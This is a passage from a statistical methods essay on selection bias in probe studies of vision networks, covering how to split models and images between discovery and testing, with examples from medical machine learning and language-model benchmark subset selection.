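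Suppose the two groups do not differ, and researchers choose the best of 32 directions whose errors are independent. They have five discovery models per group and 200 images. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani also use five models per group in their architecture comparison, and their 2,000 discovery images come to about 200 per class if the classes are equally common. The standard deviations below are only illustrative.

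A network's average response to a given direction varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its variance is 0.25. An average over five networks has a variance of 0.05, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 0.1. This difference also varies from image to image, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over 200 images reduces that variance to 1/200, or 0.005. The total variance is 0.105, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.324. Even if the true difference is zero for all 32 directions, the largest measured difference will be 2.07 standard deviations above zero on average, an apparent effect of 0.67.

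The winning direction has a large total error, and on average each source contributes to it in proportion to that source's variance. The model part makes up 0.1/0.105, or 95%, of the total, which is 0.64. The image part makes up the remaining 0.03. The expected retest results are as follows.

| | Same images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| **Same models** | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| **New models** | 0.03 | 0 |

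The false effect remains almost unchanged when the same networks are tested on new photographs. New photographs are much easier to obtain than new networks, so researchers will be tempted to run this test.

Using 2,000 discovery images per class instead of 200 lowers the apparent effect only from 0.67 to 0.66. Doubling the number of discovery models to ten per group lowers it to 0.49. With three per group, as in Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani's comparison of training methods, it would be 0.86.

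Images contribute more to the inflation than models do when there are few images, when the contrast varies a lot between images, or when seeds differ little. In the example, images and models contribute equally at ten images. With only four, the image part has a variance of 0.25, and the apparent effect is 1.22. Retesting on new images alone would leave an effect of 0.35, and retesting on new models alone would leave 0.87. Images also contribute more if the researchers have more than 100 networks per group, or if the standard deviation between seeds is 0.1 instead of 0.5 and they have about 150 images.

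Some errors can also be specific to one network and one image, such as a chance mistake by one seed on a particular picture of a horse. Replacing either the networks or the images removes them. They usually have little effect on the average, because it is taken over every combination of network and image.

The example assumes that researchers choose among 32 separate directions. If they instead search all mixtures of 32 warps, with the same variances and the idealized noise matrix, the apparent effect is about 2.4 rather than 0.67. The shares do not change, so a retest that changed only the images would still show an apparent effect of about 2.3.

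In the probe experiment, the inflation is reduced because the researchers choose probes by the sensitivity of internal activations but judge them by the drop in the logit margin. The errors that influence the choice are therefore not quite the errors in the reported score. Biau analyzes this situation as proxy selection. The bias, measured in standard deviations of the reported quantity, is the bias in the selection criterion multiplied by the correlation between the two errors. A correlation of zero would remove the bias, and a correlation of 0.5 would halve the apparent effect of 0.67 if both quantities were equally noisy.

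But a wide search can produce a large bias even when the correlation is weak. If the search raises the selection criterion by 7.5 standard deviations, a correlation of 0.3 still biases the score by about 2.3 standard deviations, more than directly selecting the best of 32 would. A network whose activations move further under a given bend will often lose more of its margin too, so assuming that the correlation is negligible would be unwise.

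### Inflation measured in medical data

Medical researchers have measured this inflation in real data by running the same analysis with and without the error. They often use cross-validation, in which they divide the data into several parts, or folds, train a classifier on all but one, test it on the remaining one, and repeat until each fold has been used for testing. The error is to choose the classifier's inputs beforehand, using data from all the folds. Ambroise and McLachlan showed in 2002 that selecting genes with the whole labelled data set before cross-validation can make random data look highly predictive (cited in Datta and Miranda Soberanis, 2026, *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*).

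Datta and Miranda Soberanis looked for the same effect in public data on Parkinson's disease. One data set contains blood samples from 59 people, 40 with the disease and 19 without, and each sample has 22,277 measurements of gene activity. They ranked these measurements by how clearly they differed between patients and controls, kept the top 50, and trained a regularized linear classifier on them. In one version, they ranked the measurements using all 59 people. In the other, they repeated the ranking inside each training fold, so the people in the test fold didn't influence it. The folds, the classifier and the tuning procedure were the same in both.

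They scored the classifier by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen control. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| How the researchers chose the inputs | Classifier | Inputs kept | AUROC, chosen on everyone | AUROC, chosen within folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between patients and controls | Linear | 50 | 0.998 | 0.711 |
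| Difference between patients and controls | Random forest | 50 | 0.963 | 0.747 |
| Difference between patients and controls | Linear | 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.797 |
| Difference between patients and controls | Random forest | 1,000 | 0.932 | 0.753 |
| Variance across people | Linear | 50 | 0.502 | 0.518 |
| Variance across people | Linear | 1,000 | 0.485 | 0.483 |

With 50 inputs, the linear classifier's accuracy fell from near perfect to moderate, a drop of 0.287 (95% confidence interval 0.096 to 0.477). The data clearly show inflation, but with only 59 people the interval is too wide to determine exactly how much. Some of the signal was real, but as in the brain-imaging experiment with objects and judgment tasks, it was impossible to tell from the inflated result how much would remain.

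Choosing inputs by their variance, without looking at the diagnoses, produced no inflation. This fits Russo and Zou's proof that selection bias can't exceed σ√(2I), where σ describes the spread of the estimates and I is the mutual information between the choice and the errors, a measure of how strongly the two depend on each other. For the best of 32 equally good candidates, the bound is 2.63 standard deviations, and the actual bias is 2.07. If the choice is independent of the errors, the bound is zero. The learned warp basis in the probe experiment is similar to the variance filter, since the researchers derive it without using any network.

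The evidence from the Parkinson's data on this point is weaker than it looks. The linear classifier performed no better than chance on inputs chosen by variance, and when it was fitted to all the data with 1,000 of these inputs, every weight was zero. A classifier that doesn't use its inputs can't show inflation, however they are chosen. A random forest would have been a better test, because it did learn from 1,000 inputs chosen by variance within folds, reaching an AUROC of 0.844. Datta and Miranda Soberanis do not report the forest's AUROC when the inputs were chosen using all participants.

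The same audit also measured the effect of testing on new recordings of the same people, which corresponds to testing a probe on new images with the same networks. In another data set, of 195 voice recordings from 32 people, the AUROC was 0.892 when one person's recordings could appear in both the training and test folds, and 0.693 when the researchers kept each person's recordings together. A third data set, with about 140 recordings from each of 42 patients, was used to predict disease severity. The model explained about 10% of the variation when the folds shared patients, but did slightly worse than predicting the average when each patient's recordings were in only one fold. It had apparently learned to recognize the patients. Picking a lucky direction is a different mechanism, but its result also depends on the particular individuals in the sample and does not carry over to others.

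Choosing inputs within folds doesn't correct for differences in how participants were recruited or samples handled. The blood samples came from two groups, identified by codes in the file names. Among patients alone, gene activity predicted which group a sample belonged to with an AUROC of 0.906. One group consisted almost entirely of patients, so some of the disease signal may have come from these differences. In the group with equal numbers of patients and controls, a random forest still separated them with an AUROC of 0.838, so the disease signal does not depend entirely on that imbalance.

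### Rubin's defense of double dipping

Rubin (2024) argues in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* that most of the practices blamed for false positives, including double dipping, leave the relevant Type I error rate at its intended level. A Type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, and a test at the 5% level should make this error in 5% of repetitions when there is no effect.

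Rubin argues that the error rate depends on which repetitions are counted. Suppose a researcher looks through 100 correlations, finds that the 57th is the largest, and tests only that one. According to Rubin, the error rate is still 5% if the researcher draws a conclusion about the 57th correlation alone, because the rate refers to imaginary repetitions in which the researcher tests that correlation every time. The other 99 don't affect it. The rate rises only if the researcher uses the result to reject a joint hypothesis that a significant result for any pair would have overturned, such as "none of the 100 pairs is related". He compares this to throwing a 20-sided die until an eight comes up. The chance of an eight on the final throw, taken by itself, was still 5%, however many throws came before.

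He also allows researchers to form and test a hypothesis on the same data, provided that the result that tests it is independent of the result that suggested it. He agrees that it is circular to count the result that suggested a hypothesis as further support for it, but he calls this a theoretical error rather than an inflated error rate.

Under Rubin's condition, reusing data is harmless when the errors in the second result are unrelated to the choice. Measuring a probe again on its discovery data fails this condition and is circular, because the errors that led to the direction's selection are still in the result.

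Researchers also usually want to draw a joint conclusion. They report that two architectures use different evidence, and they would have reported this whichever direction had ranked first. The null hypothesis is therefore that no direction separates the groups, and Rubin accepts that testing such a hypothesis requires an adjustment. By his formula, 32 independent tests at the 5% level will produce at least one significant result 81% of the time when no real difference exists. For a search over all mixtures of 32 warps, the figure is practically 100%, because the top eigenvalue of pure noise is typically between 9 and 12 s, well above the 5% threshold of 2.3 s for a fixed direction.

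To know how often researchers doing this kind of study report a difference that doesn't exist, a reader has to count repetitions that include the search. Nobody would have singled out the direction without the search, and a laboratory that repeats the study will find a different one. If researchers restricted their claim to the one direction they found, the error rate would be 5% in Rubin's imaginary series, where everyone tests that same direction each time, but that series leaves out the search.

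Even if Rubin is right about error rates, selection still inflates the apparent effect, because the two inequalities don't involve a test, a threshold or a null hypothesis. In the example with 32 directions, the average apparent effect is 0.67, although the true effect is zero.

Rubin's distinction between statistical and theoretical errors fits one cell of the two-by-two table fairly well. If a team retests its probe on new images with the same ten networks and gets 0.64, the statistical conclusion is sound, because those ten networks do respond differently. If the team then treats this difference as a fact about the architectures, it makes what Rubin would call a theoretical error. Testing the probe on newly trained networks would correct that error, but adjusting the significance level would not.

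## Dividing the models

Before searching for probes, researchers have to decide which networks to use in the search, which to save for the test, and how different the two sets should be. After choosing a probe on a few ResNets, they could test it on a ResNet trained with the same recipe but a different seed, on a ResNet trained with a different recipe, or on another kind of convolutional network. A good result on each would support a different claim.

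### What counts as one model

The size of a model group is the number of separately trained networks in it, however many measurements researchers take from each. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 short segments of brain recordings from 30 people. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about new people have 30 independent units, not 600. Likewise, testing ten held-out networks on 128 images yields 1,280 probe scores, but the group size is still ten.

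Copies of a network saved at different points of one training run are not separate in this sense, and neither are networks that started from the same pretrained network. They share chance features, so if one helps to choose a probe, another may respond to it for the same accidental reason. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) uses results for 21 language models, each at four temperatures (settings for how randomly a model picks its next word). It keeps all versions of a model on the same side of every split. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani avoid the problem by training every network from scratch with its own seed.

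### How many models to use for discovery

For their architecture comparison, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani trained ResNet-18 and the small vision transformer with ten seeds each. In each split, they used five networks per group for discovery and five for the test. In their comparison of training methods, some groups had only five networks, so they used three per group for discovery and two for the test.

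Using more networks for discovery gives better probes but leaves fewer networks for testing, which makes the estimate of what the probes do less accurate. The formulas from the last section show this trade-off. Suppose the best possible mixture of 32 warps has a true contrast of 2, and reactions vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the earlier example. For simplicity, we ignore errors from images and use the contrast itself as the held-out measurement. With ten networks per group, the results are as follows.

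| Discovery and held-out networks per group | True contrast of the chosen probe | Standard error of the held-out estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 2.5 |
| 5 and 5 | 1.20 | 0.32 | 3.8 |
| 7 and 3 | 1.43 | 0.41 | 3.5 |
| 9 and 1 | 1.56 | 0.71 | 2.2 |

The ratio measures how clearly the test would reveal the difference, and here it is highest near an even split. The best division depends on the size of the real difference. With a true contrast of 4, three discovery networks would be enough to find a good direction, and the other seven would be better saved for the test. With a true contrast of 1.2, the direction found with five discovery networks would be unrelated to the real one. Using eight would help a little, but the ratio would still be only about 0.7, so no division of ten networks would give a useful result.

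With five networks per group and a true contrast of 2, using three for discovery and two for testing gives a ratio of 1.3. Moving one more network per group to discovery would raise the ratio only to 1.4 and leave a single test network per group, which is not enough to estimate how much seeds vary. Using only two for discovery would leave too few to find the direction. Groups much smaller than five are hard to divide usefully.

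Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani divide the networks in ten different ways and average the results. Averaging reduces the effect of a lucky division, but it does not add any networks, and the overlap between the splits complicates significance testing. Each split also produces its own probes, so the average describes how well the procedure works with five discovery networks per group rather than how well a particular set of probes works. A final set derived from all ten networks would probably be better than the sets they tested, but they would have no networks left to test it on.

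Research on language models offers some evidence on how many models a stable choice needs. In *Probing Memes in LLMs*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the answers of 28 models to calculate six properties of each question in several tests, such as its difficulty. Some models answered in more than one mode, giving 53 sets of results. When the team recalculated the properties from random subsets, most properties became highly stable at about 30 to 40 sets. That is far more than five per group, but the comparison is loose because a subset of 40 contains three-quarters of all the results, which guarantees some of the stability, and because right-or-wrong answers carry less information than the continuous responses in a probe study.

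### Balancing the groups

If results vary equally across seeds in both groups, the comparison is most precise when a fixed number of networks is split evenly. In the earlier example, the difference had a variance of 0.10 with five networks per group. With eight in one group and two in the other, the variance would be 0.16.

Adding networks to only one group still reduces the variance. Increasing one group from five networks to ten lowers it from 0.10 to 0.075, but adding more to that group can never bring it below 0.05. In the comparison of standard and adversarial training, the standard group is larger, with ten trained ResNets. If all ten were available, the seven not used for discovery could have been measured in each split, instead of two. In the example, this would reduce the variance of the held-out difference from 0.25 to 0.16 with almost no extra work.

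Unequal group sizes are riskier in discovery, because a network with unusually large activations has more influence in a small group. The probes on the small group's side of the contrast are then more likely to reflect a single unusual seed.

The two halves of each group should also be similar in other respects. Bowyer and colleagues divide the range of benchmark scores into ten bands and draw source models from each, so the models used to choose questions include both weak and strong models. In a probe study, researchers could rank the seeds in each group by accuracy and assign them alternately to discovery and test. They should not balance the halves by how the networks react to the probes, because this would let the held-out networks influence the choice.

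### Holding out seeds, recipes or families

Baygin and colleagues recommend holding out the kind of unit that will be new when someone uses the result. A classifier meant for new patients should be tested on held-out patients, and one meant for other hospitals should be tested on whole held-out hospitals. For probes, the choice is whether to hold out seeds, recipes or families of models.

| Held-out models | What they share with the discovery models | Claim that a surviving separation supports |
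|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Architecture, recipe and usually training images | These recipes produce networks that react differently |
| New recipes | Architecture and usually training images | The difference holds for other ways of training these architectures |
| New families | The broad property under study, such as the use of convolution | The difference extends to other networks with that property |

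Networks trained with the same recipe from different random seeds share all of the recipe's effects. If the claim is about the recipe, researchers want to measure those effects, and the networks are independent samples of them. The same effects are an error common to all the networks if the claim is about the architecture.

Suppose the average reaction to a direction has a variance of 0.10 between recipes for the same architecture, and the variance between seeds is still 0.25. The difference between two architectures then has the following variances.

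| Networks per architecture | Part due to seeds | Part due to recipes | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seeds of one recipe | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 50 seeds of one recipe | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 5 recipes with one seed each | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Five networks with different recipes say more about the architecture than fifty with the same one.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, derive the same kind of limit for language models. If researchers shorten a test to a random sample of its questions, the sample may be harder than the full test, and similar models will then all score too low. The standard deviation of the average error across M models is proportional to √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M), where ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. With a correlation of 0.4, averaging over ten models reduces the standard deviation to 68% of its value for one model,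 and averaging over infinitely many would reduce it only to 63%.

The shared part also affects selection. Suppose the two architectures do not differ on average over recipes, and researchers choose the best of 32 independent directions using five seeds of one recipe per architecture. The winning direction will show an apparent effect of about 1.13. On new seeds of the same recipes, it will still show about 0.76, because recipes account for two-thirds of the variance. The two recipes do differ along that direction, but the difference is not due to the architectures and would average zero on newly chosen recipes.

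A study with several recipes should therefore keep all the seeds of a recipe on the same side of the split. If it divides them at random, nearly every held-out network will share a recipe with a network in the discovery set. Repeating the random split will not reveal the problem. As Baygin and colleagues point out, the results may agree closely because every split contains the same overlap.

Holding out whole recipes or families makes the test stricter but leaves fewer independent units. Twenty networks from four recipes count as four units for a claim about recipes in general. Holding out one recipe at a time lets researchers use the other three for discovery, but each test depends on a single recipe, so the results may vary widely.

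### Separating architecture from training recipe

The held-out networks in the running case were trained from new seeds, so a separation supports a claim about the two recipes that produced them. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani gave each architecture a recipe that suits it, and they acknowledge that the groups differ in both architecture and recipe. The table shows the main settings for these recipes and for the adversarially trained ResNets. An epoch is one pass through the training images, and the optimizer is the rule for adjusting the network's numbers.

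| Setting | Standard ResNet-18 | Small vision transformer | Adversarially trained ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 10 | 10 | 5 per method |
| Optimizer | SGD with Nesterov momentum | AdamW | SGD with momentum |
| Maximum epochs | 200 | 300 | 110 |
| Batch size | 512 | 512 | 256 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Learning rate | 5-epoch warm-up, then gradual decay | 20-epoch warm-up, then gradual decay | Sudden drops at epochs 55, 75 and 90 |
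| Label smoothing | 0.10 | 0.10 | None listed |

If the ResNets and transformers respond differently to a warp, the cause could be the architecture, the optimizer, the weight decay, the schedule or some combination of these. Training more seeds would not separate these causes, because every new ResNet would use the same optimizer. Even with identical recipes, one ResNet and one transformer would not support a general claim about convolutional networks and transformers.

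To separate the causes, a team could train both architectures with both recipes and compare the architectures within each recipe. But a recipe designed for one architecture may train the other badly. The groups would then differ in accuracy, which Petrini and colleagues found is closely related to how networks handle smooth warps. The team could instead train each architecture with several recipes that work well for it, choose probes using some of the recipes, and test them on the rest. The probes can also be tested on other families, because the score depends only on the outputs of a network that classifies the same ten kinds of object.

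The study of training methods uses ResNet-18 throughout, so architecture cannot explain differences between its groups of models. One group had standard training, and the other three were trained with PGD, TRADES and MART, methods that use images an algorithm has altered slightly to mislead the model. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani describe these comparisons as varying only the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimize.

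For the three adversarial methods, this agrees with the listed settings, which are identical. But the standard ResNets also differ from the adversarially trained models in the number of epochs, batch size, schedule and label smoothing. Label smoothing could affect the result directly, because it trains a network to be less than fully confident. This tends to limit the differences between the network's logits, and the probe score depends on their scale.

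The largest separations are between groups that also differ in these other ways. Standard networks separate from each adversarial group by about 1.0 to 1.2, while PGD and TRADES separate by 0.28. The adversarial methods may simply resemble each other more than they resemble standard training, which would be unsurprising. Training a few standard ResNets with the adversarial group's schedule, batch size and label setting would show how much those settings contribute to the separation.

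### Questions chosen with some language models and tried on others

Research on language models offers evidence about whether choices made with one set of models work for another. A benchmark often contains thousands of test questions, and running all of them on every new model is expensive, so researchers use the answers of some source models to choose a small subset. They then estimate a new model's full benchmark score from its answers to that subset. The source models correspond to discovery models, and the chosen questions to probes.

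Bowyer and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on seven benchmarks. Each method used 30 source models and kept 10% of the questions. In the ordinary test, the source models covered the same range of ability as the new ones. In two harder tests, the new models came from the top 30% on each benchmark, and the source models from the bottom 70% or the bottom half. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the estimated score.

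| Method | Similar models | Stronger models, sources from bottom 70% | Stronger models, sources from bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative questions that overlap little (mRMR++) | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets (Search+) | 2.5 | 8.4 | 11.3 |
| One typical question from each cluster (Anchor Points) | 4.9 | 10.1 | 11.7 |
| Questions grouped by estimated difficulty (gp-IRT) | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
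| Random questions | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Random questions with a correction (AIPW) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

Most of the methods that chose questions were better than random selection on similar models, but all of them were worse on stronger models. There, only AIPW had a lower error than plain random questions, and it also picks its questions at random, using the source models only to adjust the estimate. Model rankings also became less accurate. For mRMR++, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings fell from 0.84 to 0.51 when the sources came from the bottom half, while for random questions it barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.76.

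The choice of questions was only part of the failure. Several of these methods also fit a formula that converts answers into a score, and a formula fitted to weak models may not work for strong ones. For mRMR++, the average absolute error was 10.5, nearly as large as the root-mean-square error of 11.4. This suggests that its estimates were off by a similar amount for most models, as they would be with a bad formula. Anchor Points uses only a weighted average, but its error also more than doubled. Its weights still came from the source models, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the questions.

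Holding out a whole family had much less effect. In another test, Bowyer and colleagues excluded every model of one family, such as Qwen or Llama, from the source models and then tested on that family. The error of mRMR++ was 1.92, compared with 1.90 in the ordinary test, although the estimate was less precise. A new family apparently adds little error if its models are about as capable as the source models. Researchers who want to use probes on more accurate networks should therefore include such networks in the held-out set, whatever their family.

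Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, report that their chosen questions transferred well to models that had played no part in the choice. They used 11 models to choose about 35% of the questions in 15 benchmarks, then tested the chosen questions on three Qwen2.5 base models. In the ranking of all 14 models, those three moved by one place on average between the full benchmarks and the chosen questions, and didn't move at all in mathematics.

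This was a much easier test than Bowyer and colleagues' test on stronger models. The source models included instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, which Qwen's developers make by training the base models further. The best new model scored 47% on the full benchmarks, compared with 69% for the top source model. The smallest scored 4%, while the weakest source model scored 28%, so the smallest would have come last with almost any set of questions.

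Qian and colleagues also measured ranks, which can stay the same while scores change considerably. Rankings from randomly selected questions had a correlation of 0.91 with those from the full benchmarks, nearly as high as the 0.93 for the chosen questions. The good transfer may therefore owe little to how the questions were chosen. The team also kept about a third of the questions, and a large subset resembles the full benchmark however researchers choose it.

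*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) shows that the way questions are selected matters more when the subset is small. With ten questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, one selection method could reliably distinguish models whose accuracy differed by 12.5 points, while random selection needed a difference of 20. With 500 questions, both needed a difference of only 2. Probe studies use two probes per side, which is at the small end of this range, so the choice of probes can greatly affect the result.

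A selection may transfer better to new models if it is chosen less aggressively. Ling and colleagues draw several random subsets of questions and keep the one on which a few reference models' average scores best match their averages on a larger pool, so the reference models are used only to reject unrepresentative samples. When the new models differed from the reference models in ability, family or date, the method's error was on average 21.8% lower than that of competing methods. This fits the earlier finding that selection bias grows when the search has more freedom, although the method is designed to find a representative sample of questions, whereas a probe is meant to separate two groups.

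### Relatives of the discovery models

A held-out model closely related to a discovery model may share the chance peculiarity that led to a probe's selection. Peng and colleagues found seven questions that models of the GPT family consistently failed and most other models answered correctly. Suppose a team had searched for questions that separated a few GPT models from other companies' models, hoping to learn about a general difference in training. The team would have selected those questions, and a test on another GPT model would have confirmed the result, even though it reflected a peculiarity of one family.

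Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes when judging which of two answers is better, using trusted labels to identify the mistakes. Their main set had ten judges, made by giving five models two prompt styles each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

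Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second seed increased the effective number of judges by just 0.11. These judges probably shared more than two networks trained from scratch would, because the team's method trains a small add-on to an existing model without changing the original weights. The result therefore applies more closely to two networks that started from the same pretrained model.

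Models with different names may not be independent either. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were right about 92% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Questions that are hard for every model could produce such a correlation. But when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, using the errors of smaller open models, the average correlation between leading models hardly changed on one data set and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

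Family membership did not reliably predict which judges made similar errors. Errors were more strongly correlated within families than between them on one data set, but slightly less correlated on another. The correlation between the errors of the leading models and those of the smaller open models was much lower, averaging 0.07. Similar ability may therefore matter more than a common developer, although the experiment does not establish why.

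In a probe study, researchers could check for this kind of dependence by comparing how discovery and held-out networks respond to warps that were not used in the search. They should also list what the two sets have in common, since some of it is easy to overlook. In the running example, all the networks were trained on the same CIFAR-10 training set. If a quirk of those images affects ResNets and transformers differently, it will affect the held-out seeds the same way as the discovery seeds.

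## Dividing the images

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and a separate test set of 10,000. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani use some of these images to build the warps, some to find the probes and some to test them. The dataset is large enough to leave plenty of images for each use, but test images can still influence a result before the test begins, for example through a rule about which ones to keep.

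### Three pools of images

| Pool | Images | Taken from | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis images | 500 | Training set | Learning the mixtures of warps |
| Discovery images | 2,000 others | Training set | Estimating the contrast between the groups |
| Test images | 128 | Test set | Measuring the finished probes |

Keeping the test images apart from the discovery images matters most. It removes the selection bias that comes from the discovery images. This bias was small in the earlier example with 200 images, but it grows quickly with fewer images.

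Keeping the basis images separate from the discovery images prevents a weaker effect. Some warp mixtures may enter the basis only because of what the 500 pictures happen to contain, such as an unusual number of strong vertical edges. If the same pictures were reused for discovery, both groups would appear more sensitive to these warps than they are on other pictures. Chance has little influence on the basis at K = 64, which leaves out only 8 of the 72 original dimensions, but it can have more at K = 32, which leaves out 40.

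Learning the basis from the test images would be a worse mistake, because the warps would then be especially effective on those images. The contrast probes and the control probes share a basis, so the comparison between them might still be valid, but all the separations could be larger than on other images.

*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* measured how much less reliable a chosen set of test questions is when checked against a fresh sample. The researchers split each of four benchmarks in half at random and used the answers of 300 language models to choose small sets of questions from one half. They ranked other models on these questions, then compared that ranking with the models' ranking on the half the questions came from and their ranking on the other half. They measured reliability by the smallest accuracy gap at which the chosen questions ranked two models correctly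 at least 80% of the time.

When the researchers chose from a whole benchmark, moving to the fresh half raised this gap by at most 0.5 percentage points. The loss was larger when they chose separately within each subject, as these averages for the MMLU-Pro benchmark show.

| How the researchers chose the questions | Increase in the gap on the fresh half (points) |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.18 |
| At random within bands of model confidence | 1.12 |
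| For diversity | 1.12 |
| By estimated difficulty (tinyBenchmarks) | 1.07 |
| One typical question from each cluster (Anchor Points) | 0.37 |

Random questions can't be overfitted, since no model's answers influence the choice, yet they lost as much as any of the others. Most of the loss must therefore come from differences between the two halves, which are small when the researchers divide a single subject. The choices carried over well. Probes may not do as well, because searching for the largest difference between two groups is more affected by luck than the question-selection methods, which look for questions that represent a benchmark.

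The test pool also has to be large enough. If the ten classes are equally common, 128 test images come to about 13 per class, and each class has its own probes. If the standard deviation between images is 1, as in the earlier illustration, image sampling adds a variance of 1/13, or 0.077, to the error for one class. That is nearly as large as the 0.10 from having only five networks per group. Averaging over ten classes reduces the image variance to about 0.008. Averaging over the ten splits hardly helps, because they reshuffle the networks but use the same 128 images. The full test set has 1,000 images per class, so a larger pool would require only more computing time.

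### The filter on the test images

To choose their test images, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani go through a fixed list of 256 candidates and keep the first 128 that at least 12 of the 20 networks, including at least four of each architecture, classify correctly without any warp. This count includes the held-out networks, so in every split the results of those ten networks affect which images they are tested on.

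This breaks the separation between discovery and test, but it does not by itself favor the contrast probes over the controls. The researchers apply the filter to unwarped images, and every kind of probe gets the same 128. The margin that decides whether an image passes also drops out of the probe score. Let M be a network's margin on the unwarped image, M⁺ its average margin after the positive-side warps, and M⁻ its average margin after the negative-side warps. Then R⁺ = M − M⁺ and R⁻ = M − M⁻, so

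s = R⁺ − R⁻ = M⁻ − M⁺

For example, suppose a network has a margin of 3.0 on an unwarped picture, 1.8 after the positive-side warps and 2.6 after the negative-side warps. The losses are 1.2 and 0.4, and the score is their difference, 0.8. If the unwarped margin were 4.0 by luck, both losses would rise by 1 and the score would still be 0.8. A score based on R⁺ alone would rise from 1.2 to 2.2, so a filter that favored unwarped margins that were high by luck would inflate it.

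The filter can still change the size of the separations, because a network with a large margin on a picture will usually have a large margin on a slightly warped copy too. Every warp may have a smaller effect on pictures with large margins, or a larger one. But the filter could explain the contrast probes' whole advantage only if they beat the controls on easy pictures and not on hard ones, in which case the advantage would be real but limited to easy pictures.

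The main drawback is therefore that a separation measured this way applies only to pictures that a fair share of both groups classify correctly. The filter removes pictures that ResNets recognize and most transformers do not, and these may be the ones where the two architectures rely on the most different evidence. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) raises a similar objection to deleting leaked questions from a benchmark, since the remaining questions may not represent the original set. The filter's effect depends on how accurate the networks are. If nine in ten candidates pass, the first 128 pictures to pass come from about the first 142 candidates, so the filter removes only about 14.

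Within each split, a second filter keeps an image only if at least two held-out networks from each group are "valid" on it, which presumably means that they classify it correctly. Each group's average includes only the valid networks, so it gives more weight to networks that make fewer mistakes.

In the comparison of training methods, the first filter again requires 12 networks to get an image right but sets no minimum for each group. Some pairs of groups, such as PGD and TRADES, have only ten networks in total, so the count must include networks from outside the pair. If the count covers all ten standard ResNets and all 15 adversarially trained ones, an image can pass when all the standard networks and only two adversarially trained ones get it right. The second filter then requires only one valid held-out network per group, so a group's result on a difficult image may come from a single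 network.

Researchers can easily filter without using the held-out networks. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) applies this principle to choosing a few programming tasks for checking new versions of a coding agent. It chooses the tasks using only past runs and evaluates the choice on strictly later runs.

In a probe study, the discovery networks of each split could filter the images. To keep the same proportions, an image would pass if at least six of the ten discovery networks classify it correctly, including at least two of each architecture. The images would then differ a little between splits. To use the same images throughout, the researchers could train a few extra seeds of each architecture and use them only for filtering. They could also skip the filter and report the results for easy and hard images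 separately. This is possible because a network has a margin on every image, whether or not it classifies the image correctly. With 10,000 test images available, this last option would be the most informative.

### Selecting items by the outcome

Filtering does serious damage when it selects on the outcome that researchers want to compare. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark that measures whether a coding agent solves more tasks when it has a folder of written instructions, called a skill. Each agent has at most three scored attempts at a task with the skill and three without, so a perfect or zero score is often partly luck.

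| Score without the skill | Agent–task pairs | Better with the skill | Same | Worse with the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 823 | 365 | 458 | 0 |
| In between | 339 | 182 | 54 | 103 |
| Perfect | 259 | 0 | 193 | 66 |

A researcher who kept only the tasks with perfect scores would conclude that skills never help and often hurt. Zhang and Long also tried using the score without the skill to decide when an agent should load it. In the recorded runs, this rule appeared to add 2 to 3 percentage points. But when they shuffled the labels, so the skills could have no effect, the rule still produced a gain of 4 to 7 points. On runs that had not influenced the rule, the improvement was not significant. The same lucky or unlucky score had determined the choice and also counted in the result. In the probe experiment, the corresponding quantity is the unwarped margin, which cancels out.

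Some benchmark designers deliberately select by the outcome. In adversarial filtering, they make a test harder by removing the questions that a chosen model, the adversary, tends to answer correctly. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, examined how this affects comparisons between models. They took four sets of questions, two on whether one sentence follows from another and two on common sense, and used each of 18 language models in turn as the adversary. For each adversary, they trained many simple classifiers on its representations of the questions, removed the questions that most of the classifiers answered correctly, and repeated this until few more dropped out. They then tested copies of all 18 models, trained separately from the adversaries, on the remaining questions.

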